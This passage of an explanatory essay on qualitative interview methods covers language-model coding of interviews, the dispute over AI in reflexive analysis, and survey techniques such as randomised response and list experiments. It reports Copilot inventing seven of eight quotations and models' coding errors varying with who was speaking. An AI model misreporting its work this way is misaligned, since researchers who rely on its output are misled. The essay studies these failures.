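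For many codes, the language models' errors also depended on who was speaking, including whether the person was a refugee. The sociologists' codes showed that refugees were more likely than their hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children, but GPT-3.5's codes didn't. GPT-3.5's codes suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this. The simpler models' errors were related to who was speaking for only one of 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

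The comparison treats the sociologists' codes as correct. The simpler models learned from those codes and would have copied any bias in them, so the study shows which method best reproduces the sociologists' judgements, not which is closest to the parents' values. The language models also worked from machine translations, and have since been replaced by much better ones.

Better language models still make coding errors that change findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against results from the reference codes, the best models' codes led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and smaller models' codes for half. The most common error was missing a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged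 from 5% when models looked for humour to over 65% for some models when they classified political ideology or how a text framed an issue. Coding values is probably more like classifying ideology, because it also requires interpretation.

The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful wording offered little protection. Dishonest researchers could still have tried several models and prompts, reported only the result they liked, and found a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. The models' conclusions were no safer on tasks where human coders agreed closely.

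Yang and Wang show how much the choice of language model can change a study's findings. They used eight models to rescore children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't produce the estimate closest to the human one. When they also reanalysed data on Russian state television news, some models reversed the original finding.

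Liu and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and their expert preferred human codes to the models' codes only 51.5% of the time. This is encouraging about the models' average quality, but the researchers didn't test whether the models' errors depended on who was writing. The models also did badly on codes that required inferring a teacher's unstated intention. One such code was for tailoring support to pupils' different levels. The expert endorsed it 86% of the time when only a human had applied it, and 27% of the time when only a model had. Analysts often have to infer values in the same way, because a nurse, for example, can talk about a dosing error for ten minutes without naming any value.

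### Correcting the errors with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can estimate a model's errors by having people code a random sample of the same material. In the example of the nurses and doctors, a large enough sample would show that the model's figure was 0.5 percentage points too high for nurses and 5.5 points too low for doctors. Correcting the model's figures of 30.5% for nurses and 24.5% for doctors gives 30% for both groups.

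A real sample gives only a rough estimate of the errors, which makes the corrected result less precise. The table assumes that the model codes 1,000 interviews from each group, and that people and the model both code another 200 from each for comparison.

| Method | Average difference found (true value 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes alone | 6.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Model's codes, corrected | 0 | 3.6 points |
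| Hand-coded interviews alone | 0 | 4.6 points |

The correction is worth making here because it removes the bias and is still more precise than hand coding alone. But the analysis could easily miss a real difference of five points. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested such corrections. False positives fell to the expected rate, but the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human codes and no model kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without a correction.

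The correction also assumes that the hand coders are right. If they too overlook the value when doctors call it "disclosure", correcting the model will restore the false difference.

### Rules for the analyst

Researchers who see the analyst's influence as error try to limit it. They write a shared codebook that defines each code, hide the speaker's identity and the study's hypothesis from the coders (blind coding), or publish the transcripts so others can check the analysis.

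A codebook makes coders consistent, but they can consistently apply a one-sided definition. Blind coding, which hides the speaker's identity, helps if the coder expects doctors to care less about honesty. It doesn't help if the coder fails to recognise honesty in the words doctors use, and those words may reveal who is speaking anyway.

Open transcripts let critics catch problems that the original team missed, as the check on quotations shows, but they are less useful when researchers don't explain their codes. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes an attempt to recode interviews from a study of how researchers look after data. The published codebook listed the codes without full definitions, so the team doing the recoding had to reconstruct the definitions from the original dissertation. Of the 30 people interviewed for that study, 28 had agreed to share their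 transcripts. Nurses who had hidden errors would probably be less willing to share theirs, and those who agreed might say less in the interview if they knew that strangers would read it.

### Reflexivity

Many qualitative researchers reject the aim of removing the analyst's influence. They practise reflexivity, which means examining how their own background and choices shape the research and telling readers about it. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) give the example of interviewing students, where they consider how being professors affects what students will tell them and how they interpret it. They see a researcher's viewpoint as an asset for understanding people rather than a source of error.

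The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, leading advocates of reflexive thematic analysis, reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate" because, they argue, all coding is interpretation (quoted in Glessmer, 2026).

An analyst's background can help them understand an interview. A former nurse may hear an accusation in "we were two short that night" where an outsider hears a detail about the rota. If the nurse understands the sentence better, some interpretations are better than others, and it makes sense to ask how often an analyst's interpretation is right.

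Reflexivity also depends on analysts knowing what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were poor at this, and there is little reason to expect analysts to be much better. From a statement such as "I worked as a nurse for ten years", readers can guess which way an analyst may lean but not how strongly, so they can't tell how much to adjust the findings.

The right standard for a study depends on what the analyst claims. If she offers one way of understanding why nurses talk about deserving trust, the study can succeed even if another analyst would have offered a different one. But if she claims that nurses value honesty more than doctors do, she needs codes that mean the same thing in both groups, even if she describes her standpoint openly.

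### The objection to AI analysis

In 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. They argue that a language model can't do reflexive thematic analysis and similar methods alone, because these need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". They also object to generative AI on grounds of social and environmental justice. De Paoli quotes the letter as calling such systems "incapable of meaning making". Cotter and colleagues add that a model's lack of a life history doesn't make it neutral, because it can reproduce the stereotypes and dominant worldviews in its training data.

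De Paoli replies that researchers should test what a person and a model can do together instead of asking whether a machine can understand. He reanalysed one of the datasets on which Copilot had failed. Copilot had received all the interviews and every step of the analysis in one prompt. It found themes for the parents but not for the professionals who worked with them, and it invented seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time, separated the steps, and obtained themes for both groups. At least 20 of the passages it extracted also appeared in the original paper.

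This is good evidence that the procedure caused much of Copilot's failure. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's analysis was good, because De Paoli matched the themes himself, mostly from their labels. To the objection that nobody can see how a model reaches its conclusions, he replies that people trust aeroplanes without understanding them. But people trust aeroplanes because of their safety record, and language models have no comparable record for coding interviews.

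Other critics of the letter accept many of its concerns but not a complete ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that rejecting the technology entirely could isolate qualitative research, and call for critical and ethical use. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis in which people stay in charge. The founder of an AI platform for qualitative research wrote in Times Higher Education that thousands of researchers already use such tools reflexively. He has a commercial interest, and the number of users doesn't show how well the tools work.

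The letter's central objection is that interpretation must come from a person who can reflect on their own life. Someone who holds this view will reject a model's themes even if they are identical to a human's, so better results wouldn't answer the objection. The argument is much weaker when a researcher only wants to count how many interviewees mention honesty. The main worry then is whether the model detects mentions of honesty equally well for all interviewees, which researchers can test by having people code a sample from each group.

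## Do interviews show what people value, or only how they justify themselves?

A nurse may sincerely tell a careful interviewer that she puts honesty above her own safety, and a competent analyst may interpret her answer correctly, but she may still hide her next dosing error. Some sociologists think such cases show the limits of interviews. They argue that interviews reveal how people describe and justify themselves, and that researchers who want to explain what people do should watch them. Others reply that hiding one error wouldn't prove that honesty doesn't matter to the nurse.

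### When words and deeds disagree

The dispute goes back to a study that the American sociologist Richard LaPiere published in 1934, when prejudice against Asians was widespread in the United States. He travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campsites. Only one turned them away. Six months later, he wrote to the same businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no. Tavory reports in *Interviews and Inference* (2020) that the only one to say yes mentioned the couple's visit.

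The missing replies can't explain the result. Even if the 123 businesses that didn't reply had all said yes, 47% of the 251 would have refused Chinese guests in writing, compared with 0.4% in person. A more serious problem is that the couple arrived with a white American. The person who answered the letter also may not have been the one who served them, and because the letter asked about Chinese guests in general, that person may have pictured someone quite unlike this couple. Because almost every business served the couple, the study can't show whether the more hostile owners were more likely to refuse. It shows that a stated policy can be a very bad guide to how a business treats guests in person, but not that attitudes have no effect on behaviour.

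*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) compares it with a newer study that found the opposite mismatch between words and actions. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian described a black male applicant with a criminal record to employers in a survey, and 61.7% said they would be likely to hire him. When men posing as such applicants applied for real jobs, employers called back only 14.7% of the time. Competition may explain part of the gap, since an employer can be willing to hire six of ten applicants and still call only two, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fourfold difference.

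LaPiere's hoteliers sounded more prejudiced than they acted, and Pager and Quillian's employers sounded less so. Tavory attributes both gaps to people saying what was respectable at the time. Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap by always assuming that people behave worse than they say they would.

What people say can still predict what they do fairly well on average. A 2006 meta-analysis by Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín put the mean correlation between attitudes and behaviour at .52, and for voting it can reach .85. If half of a group of nurses say they would report an error and half actually would, a correlation of .52 means that 76 in 100 would act as they said, compared with 50 if their answers and actions were unrelated. Jerolmack and Khan object that psychologists did most of this research in laboratories, and cite older reviews that often found no relationship.

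### The attitudinal fallacy

Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how people act in situations from what they say about themselves. They don't think lying is the main problem. They borrow an example from 1958 of a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then goes shopping with a friend she competes with and buys a dress she hadn't planned for. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the interview or the purchase shows her real attitude, because each situation brought out a different response.

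If they are right, better questions won't solve the problem, since there may be no single attitude to uncover. Interviewing people alone also leaves out part of what explains their behavior, in this case the friend.

Jerolmack and Khan recommend ethnography, in which researchers spend months or years among people and see what they do as well as hear what they say. Their best example is Annette Lareau's study of American families. In interviews, middle-class and working-class mothers expressed similar beliefs about devoting themselves intensively to their children. But when Lareau watched the families, she found that middle-class parents filled their children's days with sports and music lessons and negotiated with the children, while working-class parents gave their children more free time and firmer orders. The parents took these habits so much for granted that they couldn't easily have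 described them to an interviewer.

The fallacy can also lead researchers to predict behaviour from the quality of someone's reasons. *Habits of the Heart*, a 1985 book based mainly on interviews, describes a man called Brian who had recently committed himself to his family but gave only weak moral grounds for doing so. The book concludes that the commitment itself was precarious. Jerolmack and Khan point out that nobody had observed this. Their criticism seems right, especially since many people in Haidt's experiments held firmly to moral judgements they couldn't justify.

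The article is more moderate than its title. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews show how people see their lives and can help reconstruct events that no researcher witnessed. The two authors also accept inferring behaviour from answers when there is evidence that such answers predict it, as with election polls. They mainly object to researchers who assume that answers predict behaviour without testing whether they do.

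### What observation misses

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that it is too narrow to ask only whether attitudes match behaviour. They use interviews to learn how people classify others, what they imagine and which ideals they hold, as well as what they do. An observer can see the nurse fill in an error form without knowing why she did it. Some behaviour, such as sexual fidelity, is also hard or impossible to observe, so interviews may be the best source despite their inaccuracy.

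Interviewers can also plan comparisons more easily than ethnographers. Lamont interviewed upper-middle-class men with similar education and occupations in France and the United States, and compared how they used morality, money and culture to distinguish themselves from others. An ethnographer usually has to study whichever group lets her in, and her findings may depend on whom she happens to meet.

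Jerolmack and Khan agree that talking is a form of behaviour, but deny that it reveals other kinds. Lamont found that the Americans stressed morality more than the French did in interviews. Americans also report going to church about twice as often as they do, while surveys in Europe show no such exaggeration. This suggests that Americans care more about being seen, or seeing themselves, as religious, which fits Lamont's finding, but it gives no reason to think that they behave more morally. Her comparison is evidence of which standards people invoke, but it would take further evidence to show how much those standards matter to each person.

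Three sociologists replied in the same journal issue as *Talk Is Cheap*. In *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, Karen Cerulo, who studies culture and thought, suggested three ways to moderate the critique in *Talk Is Cheap*. According to Tavory, Cerulo and Paul DiMaggio both think researchers can get around the worst problems of inference. DiMaggio argued that interviewers can guard against misleading answers when they choose interviewees, ask questions and analyse the results. He also pointed out that researchers who collect data from individuals can still analyse relationships and groups.

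Stephen Vaisey answered that what people say predicts what they do better than Jerolmack and Khan suggest. He added that people's attitudes can influence which situations they enter. Suppose that 80% of nurses report their errors on wards that welcome reports, but only 30% do on wards that punish nurses for reporting, regardless of how much they value honesty. Comparing nurses on the same ward would then suggest that their values make no difference. But if 70% of the nurses who care most about honesty choose a welcoming ward, and only 30% of the others do, then 65% of the first group will report their errors, compared with 45% of the second, because their values influenced where they work.

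This is a good answer to the claim that situations matter more than attitudes, but it applies only to people who can choose their situations. A nurse who needs the only job in town, for example, can't choose a ward by how much its staff value honesty.

Fjær (2018), in *Til forsvar for kvalitative intervju* ("In defence of qualitative interviews"), objects that the critics treat everything in an interview as equally distorted. A listener can tell a vague statement of principle from a detailed story, and people sometimes say things that damage the image they want to present. Fjær cites a study of 21 Norwegian mothers who used and sold drugs. If interviewees only presented themselves well, these women would have hidden how their drug dealing harmed their children. Many stressed their good relationships with their children, but some also described losing custody, or selling amphetamine cheaply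 to their daughters' boyfriends so that the girls wouldn't be offered worse drugs. Such stories are more credible because they are unflattering. Still, 19 of the women were interviewed in prison, and the authorities already knew much of what they might otherwise have hidden.

### Values that people can't easily state

Critics of interviewing disagree about what to use instead. In *Motivation and Justification* (2009), Vaisey argued that interviews are a poor way to study the values that motivate people, but he recommended questionnaires rather than observation.

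Vaisey was responding partly to an influential theory that Ann Swidler proposed in 1986. She compared culture to a tool kit of habits, skills and styles from which people build ways of acting, and denied that it influences action by supplying people's ultimate values. On this view, interviewees who invoke their values may only be choosing a suitable justification. Vaisey thought that people do have moral dispositions that guide their actions, but that these are mostly unconscious and so hard to describe. In his view, when an interviewer asks people to explain a decision, they make up a justification on the spot. Nisbett and Wilson had said much the same about other kinds of judgement.

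Vaisey argued that a questionnaire with fixed answers comes closer than an interview to everyday moral decisions, because people answer it quickly and intuitively. He compared an interview about one's own mind to describing a criminal to a police artist, and a fixed-choice question to picking the criminal out of a line-up. Someone who describes the criminal badly may still recognise the face, and a teenager who can't explain her moral outlook may still recognise it in a list.

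Vaisey tested this with the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed American teenagers and interviewed some of them. In the survey, teenagers chose from a short list how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right or wrong. The options included doing what would make them happy and following God or scripture. In the interviews, teenagers gave vague and even contradictory accounts of how they made moral decisions. Yet their choice from the list in 2002 was, in his words, "a very good overall predictor" of what they reported doing three years later, including drinking, taking drugs, cheating at school, cutting class and keeping secrets from their parents.

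Jerolmack and Khan object that Vaisey predicted one set of survey answers from another, and that nobody observed the behaviour. Suppose that 40% of teenagers drink, whichever answer they choose to the moral question. Those who choose God or scripture also want to appear devout, so half of the drinkers among them deny it, and all other drinkers admit it. In the survey, 20% of the religious group and 40% of the rest would report drinking. The moral question would then predict what teenagers say about drinking, but not whether they drink. A passing mood is unlikely to have produced Vaisey's result, given the three-year gap, but a wish to appear devout can last for years.

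The comparison between the two methods was also unequal. The survey question was about an imaginary situation, whereas the interviewers asked teenagers to recall a real occasion when they hadn't known what was right and to explain how they had decided. It is harder to give a clear account of a confusing event than to choose a general rule. A fairer test would be to ask the same question in both formats, code the interview answers into the survey's categories, and see which answers better predicted behaviour that someone else had recorded.

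The line-up comparison also has a weakness, because a witness can pick only from the people in the line. Similarly, a teenager whose main concern is loyalty to her friends has to choose something else if the questionnaire doesn't list loyalty. People may also find it harder to recognise their own views than Vaisey's comparison implies, since Hall's participants failed to notice about half of their reversed opinions. Lamont and Swidler add that his approach relies on the disputed assumption that people have one deep and fairly unified set of values that a single question could reveal. Vaisey's results make it plausible that people can hold values they express badly, but don't establish that questionnaires predict actual behaviour better than interviews do.

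In *What good are interviews for thinking about culture*, Pugh (2013) calls Vaisey and scholars who share his view "cognitive culturalists" and argues that they underestimate what interviews contain. As Fjær explains, Pugh distinguishes four kinds of information: how interviewees present themselves as honourable, the strong feelings they express in words or gestures, the images and frames through which they see things, and how they say they feel about their own feelings.

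The nurse might say that honesty comes first, fall silent while describing the wrong dose, and then add, "I was relieved nobody had noticed, and I'm still ashamed of that." Her relief contradicts her first statement, so an analyst who wants one consistent attitude has to discard one or the other. Pugh would keep both and ask what produced the conflict. A nurse who mentioned honesty only to make a good impression would have no obvious reason to admit her relief, and on Taylor's account her shame at it suggests that she does value honesty.

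Contradictions aren't always evidence of feeling. The nurse may have constructed a different answer to each question, or the interviewer may have misread a pause. Jerolmack and Khan also caution that emotions arise between people and often pass quickly, so shame she feels in front of an interviewer might not trouble her at work. Pugh's approach is most convincing when the nurse names the feeling herself and returns to it without prompting.

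### Deciding what to infer

Later researchers have tried to ask narrower questions than whether interviews are trustworthy. Tavory divides the parts of an interview according to how much they reveal about life outside it. He calls a passage "open" if researchers can cautiously take it as a description of other situations. Questions about who did what, when and how often, such as "What did you do after you noticed the wrong dose?", produce open passages. People can still lie or forget, but they have facts to report. Answers about voting are also fairly open, because casting a vote resembles answering a question.

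"Closed" passages reveal little about anything outside the interview. Tavory's example is asking people what they would pay to protect a national park when they have never thought about parks in terms of money. Carson and Groves would disagree in cases where respondents believe their answers could affect a decision. But Tavory's warning applies to many hypothetical moral dilemmas, such as a choice the nurse has never had to make between a promotion and telling the truth.

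Most passages are "refracted", meaning they relate indirectly to the rest of a person's life. The nurse may say what matters most to her in different words from those she would use with colleagues, but she is probably drawing on the same ideas. Swidler found, for example, that Americans switched between talking about love as a grand romance and as the daily work of living together. Her interviews couldn't predict what a particular couple would do, but they showed which ideas about love people had available.

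Tavory also argues that words can shape what happens by influencing other people. A hotel owner who says he won't serve Chinese guests is making a threat, and most Chinese travellers who hear of it will stay away. He might have served them if they had come, but since they don't, his words come true. From 1936 to 1966, black American motorists used a guide called *The Negro Motorist Green Book* to find places that would serve them, and many presumably avoided places it didn't list. Few travellers would have dared to test the hotels as LaPiere's couple did, so the letters may have been a better guide to how the hotels affected Chinese people in general than his 250 successful visits suggest.

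This mechanism depends on other people hearing the words. If the nurse tells her colleagues that she would report any error, they may stop asking her to cover for them. If she says it only in a confidential interview, nobody will treat it as a promise. Privacy may make her more truthful, but it also removes one way her words could affect her later behaviour.

In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, Small and Cook (2021) address the different problem of whether the motive people give for a past action was their real one. They examine only actions that people thought about beforehand, and identify five ways the answer can go wrong. The table gives one of their examples for each.

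| Problem | Example | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A wife said she and her husband shared the childcare, but he asked her when she wanted him to put the baby to bed | Watching the couple at dinner |
| Recall error | Burglars had trouble remembering how they chose a route through a house | Having them act out a burglary in a video game |
| Reasonableness bias (giving a sensible motive invented afterwards) | People said they fled a house after an explosion to escape further ones, which nobody could have foreseen | Checking what they knew at the time |
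| Intentionality bias (making an unplanned act sound deliberate) | People gave reasons for confiding in someone who had merely happened to be there | Asking how the conversation came about instead of why |
| Single-motive bias (stopping at the first motive) | A migrant said she stayed in San Francisco because it snows in Washington, and later that she had found work | Asking again |

Small and Cook argue that a remedy must fit the problem. An interviewer who suspects the migrant of lying about the snow may try to catch her in a lie, when she has told the truth but left out the more important part. Outside evidence must also concern the same thing as the interviewee's statement. If a woman says she wanted her baby and the father says the pregnancy was an accident, he may be describing only his own intentions.

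One of Small and Cook's examples comes close to an interview about values. In rural China, parents told Cook that they valued sons and daughters equally. When she asked how their plans for more children would have changed if a particular son had been born a daughter, their answers revealed a preference they had denied. Asking about a specific alternative made it harder for them to repeat the approved principle. Asking the nurse whether she would still have reported the error if the patient had been asleep could work in the same way. But Small and Cook leave out actions that people take without reflection, and if Vaisey is right, these include many of the actions in which values matter most.

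*Qualitative Literacy* (2022), by Mario Small and Jessica Calarco, proposes five signs that readers can use to recognize good interview or ethnographic research. The researcher conveys how people understand their own situation (cognitive empathy), shows differences among them (heterogeneity), gives concrete events instead of generalities (palpability), pursues unexpected answers (follow-up), and considers how their own presence affected the findings (self-awareness). By these standards, a study that reports only that "nurses value honesty" is poor, while one that shows how the nurse first names "honesty", then describes her white lies, and finally arrives at "deserved trust" is much better. The criteria are more reliable for detecting careless work than for detecting false answers, since a nurse can invent a concrete and detailed story.

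### Are deeds better evidence?

The behaviour of LaPiere's hoteliers may have been as misleading as their words, although they are usually cited to show that words can mislead. Serving a Chinese couple didn't show that they had no prejudice. As Tavory notes, it is easier to be racist in the abstract than to turn away people standing at the desk. The hoteliers' letters saying they would refuse Chinese guests were probably better evidence of what they thought of Chinese people than their behaviour was.

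Dockery and Bedeian's *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) avoids this conclusion by defining a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. Under this definition, LaPiere found a discrepancy between people's true attitudes and their questionnaire answers. The definition works poorly for values. If people's actions determined what they valued, nobody could fail to live up to their values, yet people often fail to and feel guilty about it.

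The simplest reason that behavior can misrepresent people's values is weakness. At the end of a double shift, a nurse may leave an error unreported because the form takes half an hour, then lie awake over it. Habit can mislead in the opposite direction. A nurse who has filled in the form two hundred times may report an error as automatically as she washes her hands, and her report may reflect the hospital's routine more than her values.

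Poverty limits how far people can act on their values. The parents in Lareau's study behaved differently, but sports and music lessons cost money, so their behaviour alone doesn't show that they wanted different things for their children. Jerolmack and Khan describe a Philadelphia man, Mike, who missed Parents' Day at his son's school and blamed a warrant for his arrest. The ethnographer Alice Goffman (critics later questioned parts of her fieldwork) concluded that he had stayed away because he couldn't pay the school fees. Once he had paid them, he proudly attended a meeting with the teacher. Observation exposed his excuse, but seeing only his absence would have wrongly suggested that he didn't care about his son's education.

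Fear can lead people to hide their values from an observer as well as from an interviewer. Small and Cook point out that people under someone else's power, such as employees with their bosses, often change their behaviour to conceal what they think. An observer also can't distinguish a nurse who decided not to report an error from one who never noticed it.

How much an action tells us about a person's values depends on what the person risked or gave up to do it. Suppose that half of all nurses care strongly about honesty. On a ward where managers welcome error reports, 90% of these nurses report their errors, and so do 80% of the others. On a ward where managers punish nurses for reporting, only 30% of the nurses who care strongly about honesty and 5% of the others report theirs. The table shows how likely a nurse is to care strongly about honesty, given her ward and whether she reported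 her errors.

| Ward | If she reports an error | If she stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes reports | 53% | 33% |
| Punishes reports | 86% | 42% |

Reporting an error on the welcoming ward is almost no evidence that a nurse values honesty, because nearly everyone there does it. On the punishing ward, reporting is strong evidence that she does, but silence is only weak evidence that she doesn't, since most nurses who care about honesty also stay silent. Neither an observer nor an algorithm that infers values from behaviour can interpret reporting or silence without knowing how the ward treats nurses who report errors. The nurse can tell an interviewer what she was afraid of, though she may exaggerate the danger to excuse herself.

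### Which claims survive

The critique shows that researchers can't infer that the nurse reports her mistakes from her statement "I would never hide a mistake", or that someone's commitment is weak from a confused explanation of it. To predict behaviour, researchers need evidence that similar answers have predicted similar behaviour, preferably observed behaviour. Small and Cook's methods can make a claim about a past motive more credible, but the claim remains open to doubt if the interview is the only evidence.

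Even if interviews show only how people justify themselves, those justifications are direct evidence of the standards people use to do so. If nurses on one ward defend their decisions by appealing to patients' trust, and nurses on another cite the rules, the researcher has learned what each group expects a listener to accept, whether or not the two groups behave differently.

The claim that honesty matters to this particular nurse is harder to judge. The critique doesn't refute it, since people can hold values they fail to act on, but her saying so isn't enough to establish it. A value that never affected her choices, her regrets or her opinion of other people would be hard to tell from a slogan. Better evidence would be that she had reported an error when it was dangerous to do so, or that she was ashamed of a time she didn't. An observer might have seen her report the error, but would probably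 have had to ask her about the shame.

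## Which methods detect or reduce misreporting?

To get truthful answers about feelings such as shame, researchers can let people answer in private, disguise each person's answer so that nobody can hold it against them, reward honesty, or ask in a way that makes a false answer harder to keep up. Most of these methods address concealment, and they help much less when people are mistaken about themselves or have no settled view.

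### Answering in private

The simplest way to reduce misreporting is to remove the interviewer. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a live telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. All three groups answered questions about creditable and embarrassing facts from their studies, and the researchers compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates who used the web revealed more sensitive information and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer, and results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

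The records make this experiment more convincing than most such comparisons, which rely on the assumption that the more embarrassing answer is truer. The records also let the researchers check whether the three methods had simply attracted different people.

Attitudes leave no record to check answers against. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* reports a Pew Research Center comparison in which the share of people satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. Telephone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. People probably try to sound happier and more sympathetic to a stranger on the telephone, but the gaps alone don't show which answers were closer to the truth.

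Researchers can also create privacy during an in-person interview. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists secret ballots, screens between the interviewer and the respondent, and recorded questions played through headphones. These measures don't make the results less precise, so they are often the best choice when respondents worry about the interviewer or someone else in the room.

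They don't help a nurse who worries about where her answers will end up, because the researcher can usually still link those answers to her name. One researcher who asked about taking part in riots labelled the sensitive answers with random codes that could be matched to names only at her home university, out of reach of the local authorities. A promise of confidentiality is easier to give but less reliable. Einarsen and Våland, in *From research question to research design*, an unfinished working paper, report that such promises have had mixed results and sometimes made people more worried.

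The main drawback of having a nurse answer privately on a form is that no interviewer is there to notice that she hesitated over "honesty" and ask what she means by it. One compromise is to talk to her for most of the hour and hand her a tablet for the few questions she is most likely to misreport. This protects her from the interviewer's disapproval, but she may still deceive herself to avoid her own. It also doesn't help if she has no settled view, because she will still make one up.

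### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed an interview method that keeps a recorded answer from showing for certain which view the respondent holds. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many nurses agree with the statement "Protecting a colleague matters more to me than telling a patient the truth." Each nurse draws a card from a shuffled pack and shows it to nobody. Seven in ten cards carry this statement, and the rest carry its denial. She answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the statement on her card is true of her, so a "yes" could come from a nurse with either view.

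Let π be the share of nurses who put the colleague first, *p* the chance of drawing the sensitive statement, and λ the share who answer yes. Nurses who put the colleague first say yes if they draw the sensitive statement, and the others say yes if they draw its denial:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Multiplying this out gives λ = (2*p* − 1)π + 1 − *p*, and therefore

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

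With *p* = 0.7, if 42% of nurses say yes, the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(1.4 − 1) = 0.12/0.4 = 0.30. The researcher can estimate that 30% of nurses put the colleague first without learning which ones did.

The cards make the estimate less precise. With *n* nurses, its variance is λ(1 − λ)/[*n*(2*p* − 1)²], compared with π(1 − π)/*n* for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. In this example, the variance is 1.52/*n* instead of 0.21/*n*, about seven times as large. A study of 1,000 nurses would have a standard error of 3.9 percentage points instead of 1.4, and it would need about 7,250 nurses to match the precision of asking 1,000 directly.

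Changing the mix of cards trades precision against protection. The table assumes that 30% of nurses really do put the colleague first.

| Chance of drawing the sensitive statement | Share who say yes | Chance that a nurse who says yes puts the colleague first | Variance compared with a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46% | 39% | 30 times |
| 0.7 | 42% | 50% | 7 times |
| 0.9 | 34% | 79% | 1.7 times |

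At *p* = 0.5, a "yes" would reveal nothing about the nurse, but the answers would also reveal nothing about the group, so the formula would divide by zero.

The method also relies on people following odd instructions. A nurse who rejects the sensitive statement but draws the card with its denial has to say "yes", which may feel like a confession. If one nurse in ten says "no" whatever the card says, the share of yeses falls from 42% to 37.8% and the estimate from 30% to 19.5%. A direct question would produce an estimate that low only if about a third of the nurses who put the colleague first denied it. If a nurse sincerely but wrongly believes that she puts patients first, her answer will reflect that mistake even when she follows the instructions.

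### Hiding an answer in a count

A list experiment also gives people deniability, but is easier to explain. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive item. Everyone says how many items apply to them, but not which. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive item applies to.

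PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* illustrates the arithmetic of list experiments with an American survey that asked people how many things on a list would make them angry. Southerners averaged 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the same list with a black family moving in next door added. The difference of 0.42 implies that the added item would anger 42% of Southerners.

This method doesn't always hide a person's answer. Someone to whom every item applies has to give the highest possible number, which reveals the sensitive answer. An answer of zero also reveals it when the sensitive answer is that the person does *not* support someone. Researchers therefore choose harmless items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them.

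### A dangerous opinion

Kuran would expect Russians who oppose Vladimir Putin to hide it. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) used list experiments to test whether they did. In January 2015 they asked a national sample how many politicians on a list they supported. Respondents who saw three names supported 1.11 on average, and those who saw the same three names plus Putin's supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. This five-point gap could have been due to chance, and the researchers concluded that his popularity was largely real.

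When the researchers repeated the experiment from 2020 to 2022, the gap was usually around 20 points. If the method were sound, this would suggest that about a fifth of Russians were now pretending to support Putin. As a placebo test, they also ran the experiment with Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him, so a sound method should have found no gap. The table shows the percentages who supported each man. For Putin, it uses the lists that placed him among earlier Russian and Soviet leaders.

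| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, from the list | Castro, asked directly | Castro, from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88 | 79 | 60 | 51 |
| March 2021 | 63 | 44 | 56 | 34 |
| June 2022 | 84 | 63 | 54 | 40 |

Support for Castro was also lower on the lists than in answers to direct questions. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. If Castro's gap measures deflation alone, subtracting it from Putin's gap leaves 0 points of pretended support in 2015, −3 in 2021 and 7 in 2022. Each list estimate has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so all three remainders are too small to be meaningful.

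The researchers think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested than that Russians had begun to lie about Castro, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. An earlier version, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues' *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2022), also considers the possibility that deflation varies by politician, in which case the lists can't measure anyone's support. The same difficulty arises with their 2021 estimates for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The lists and the direct questions both put his support at around 20%, but if the lists were deflated for him too, he had more supporters than either method found.

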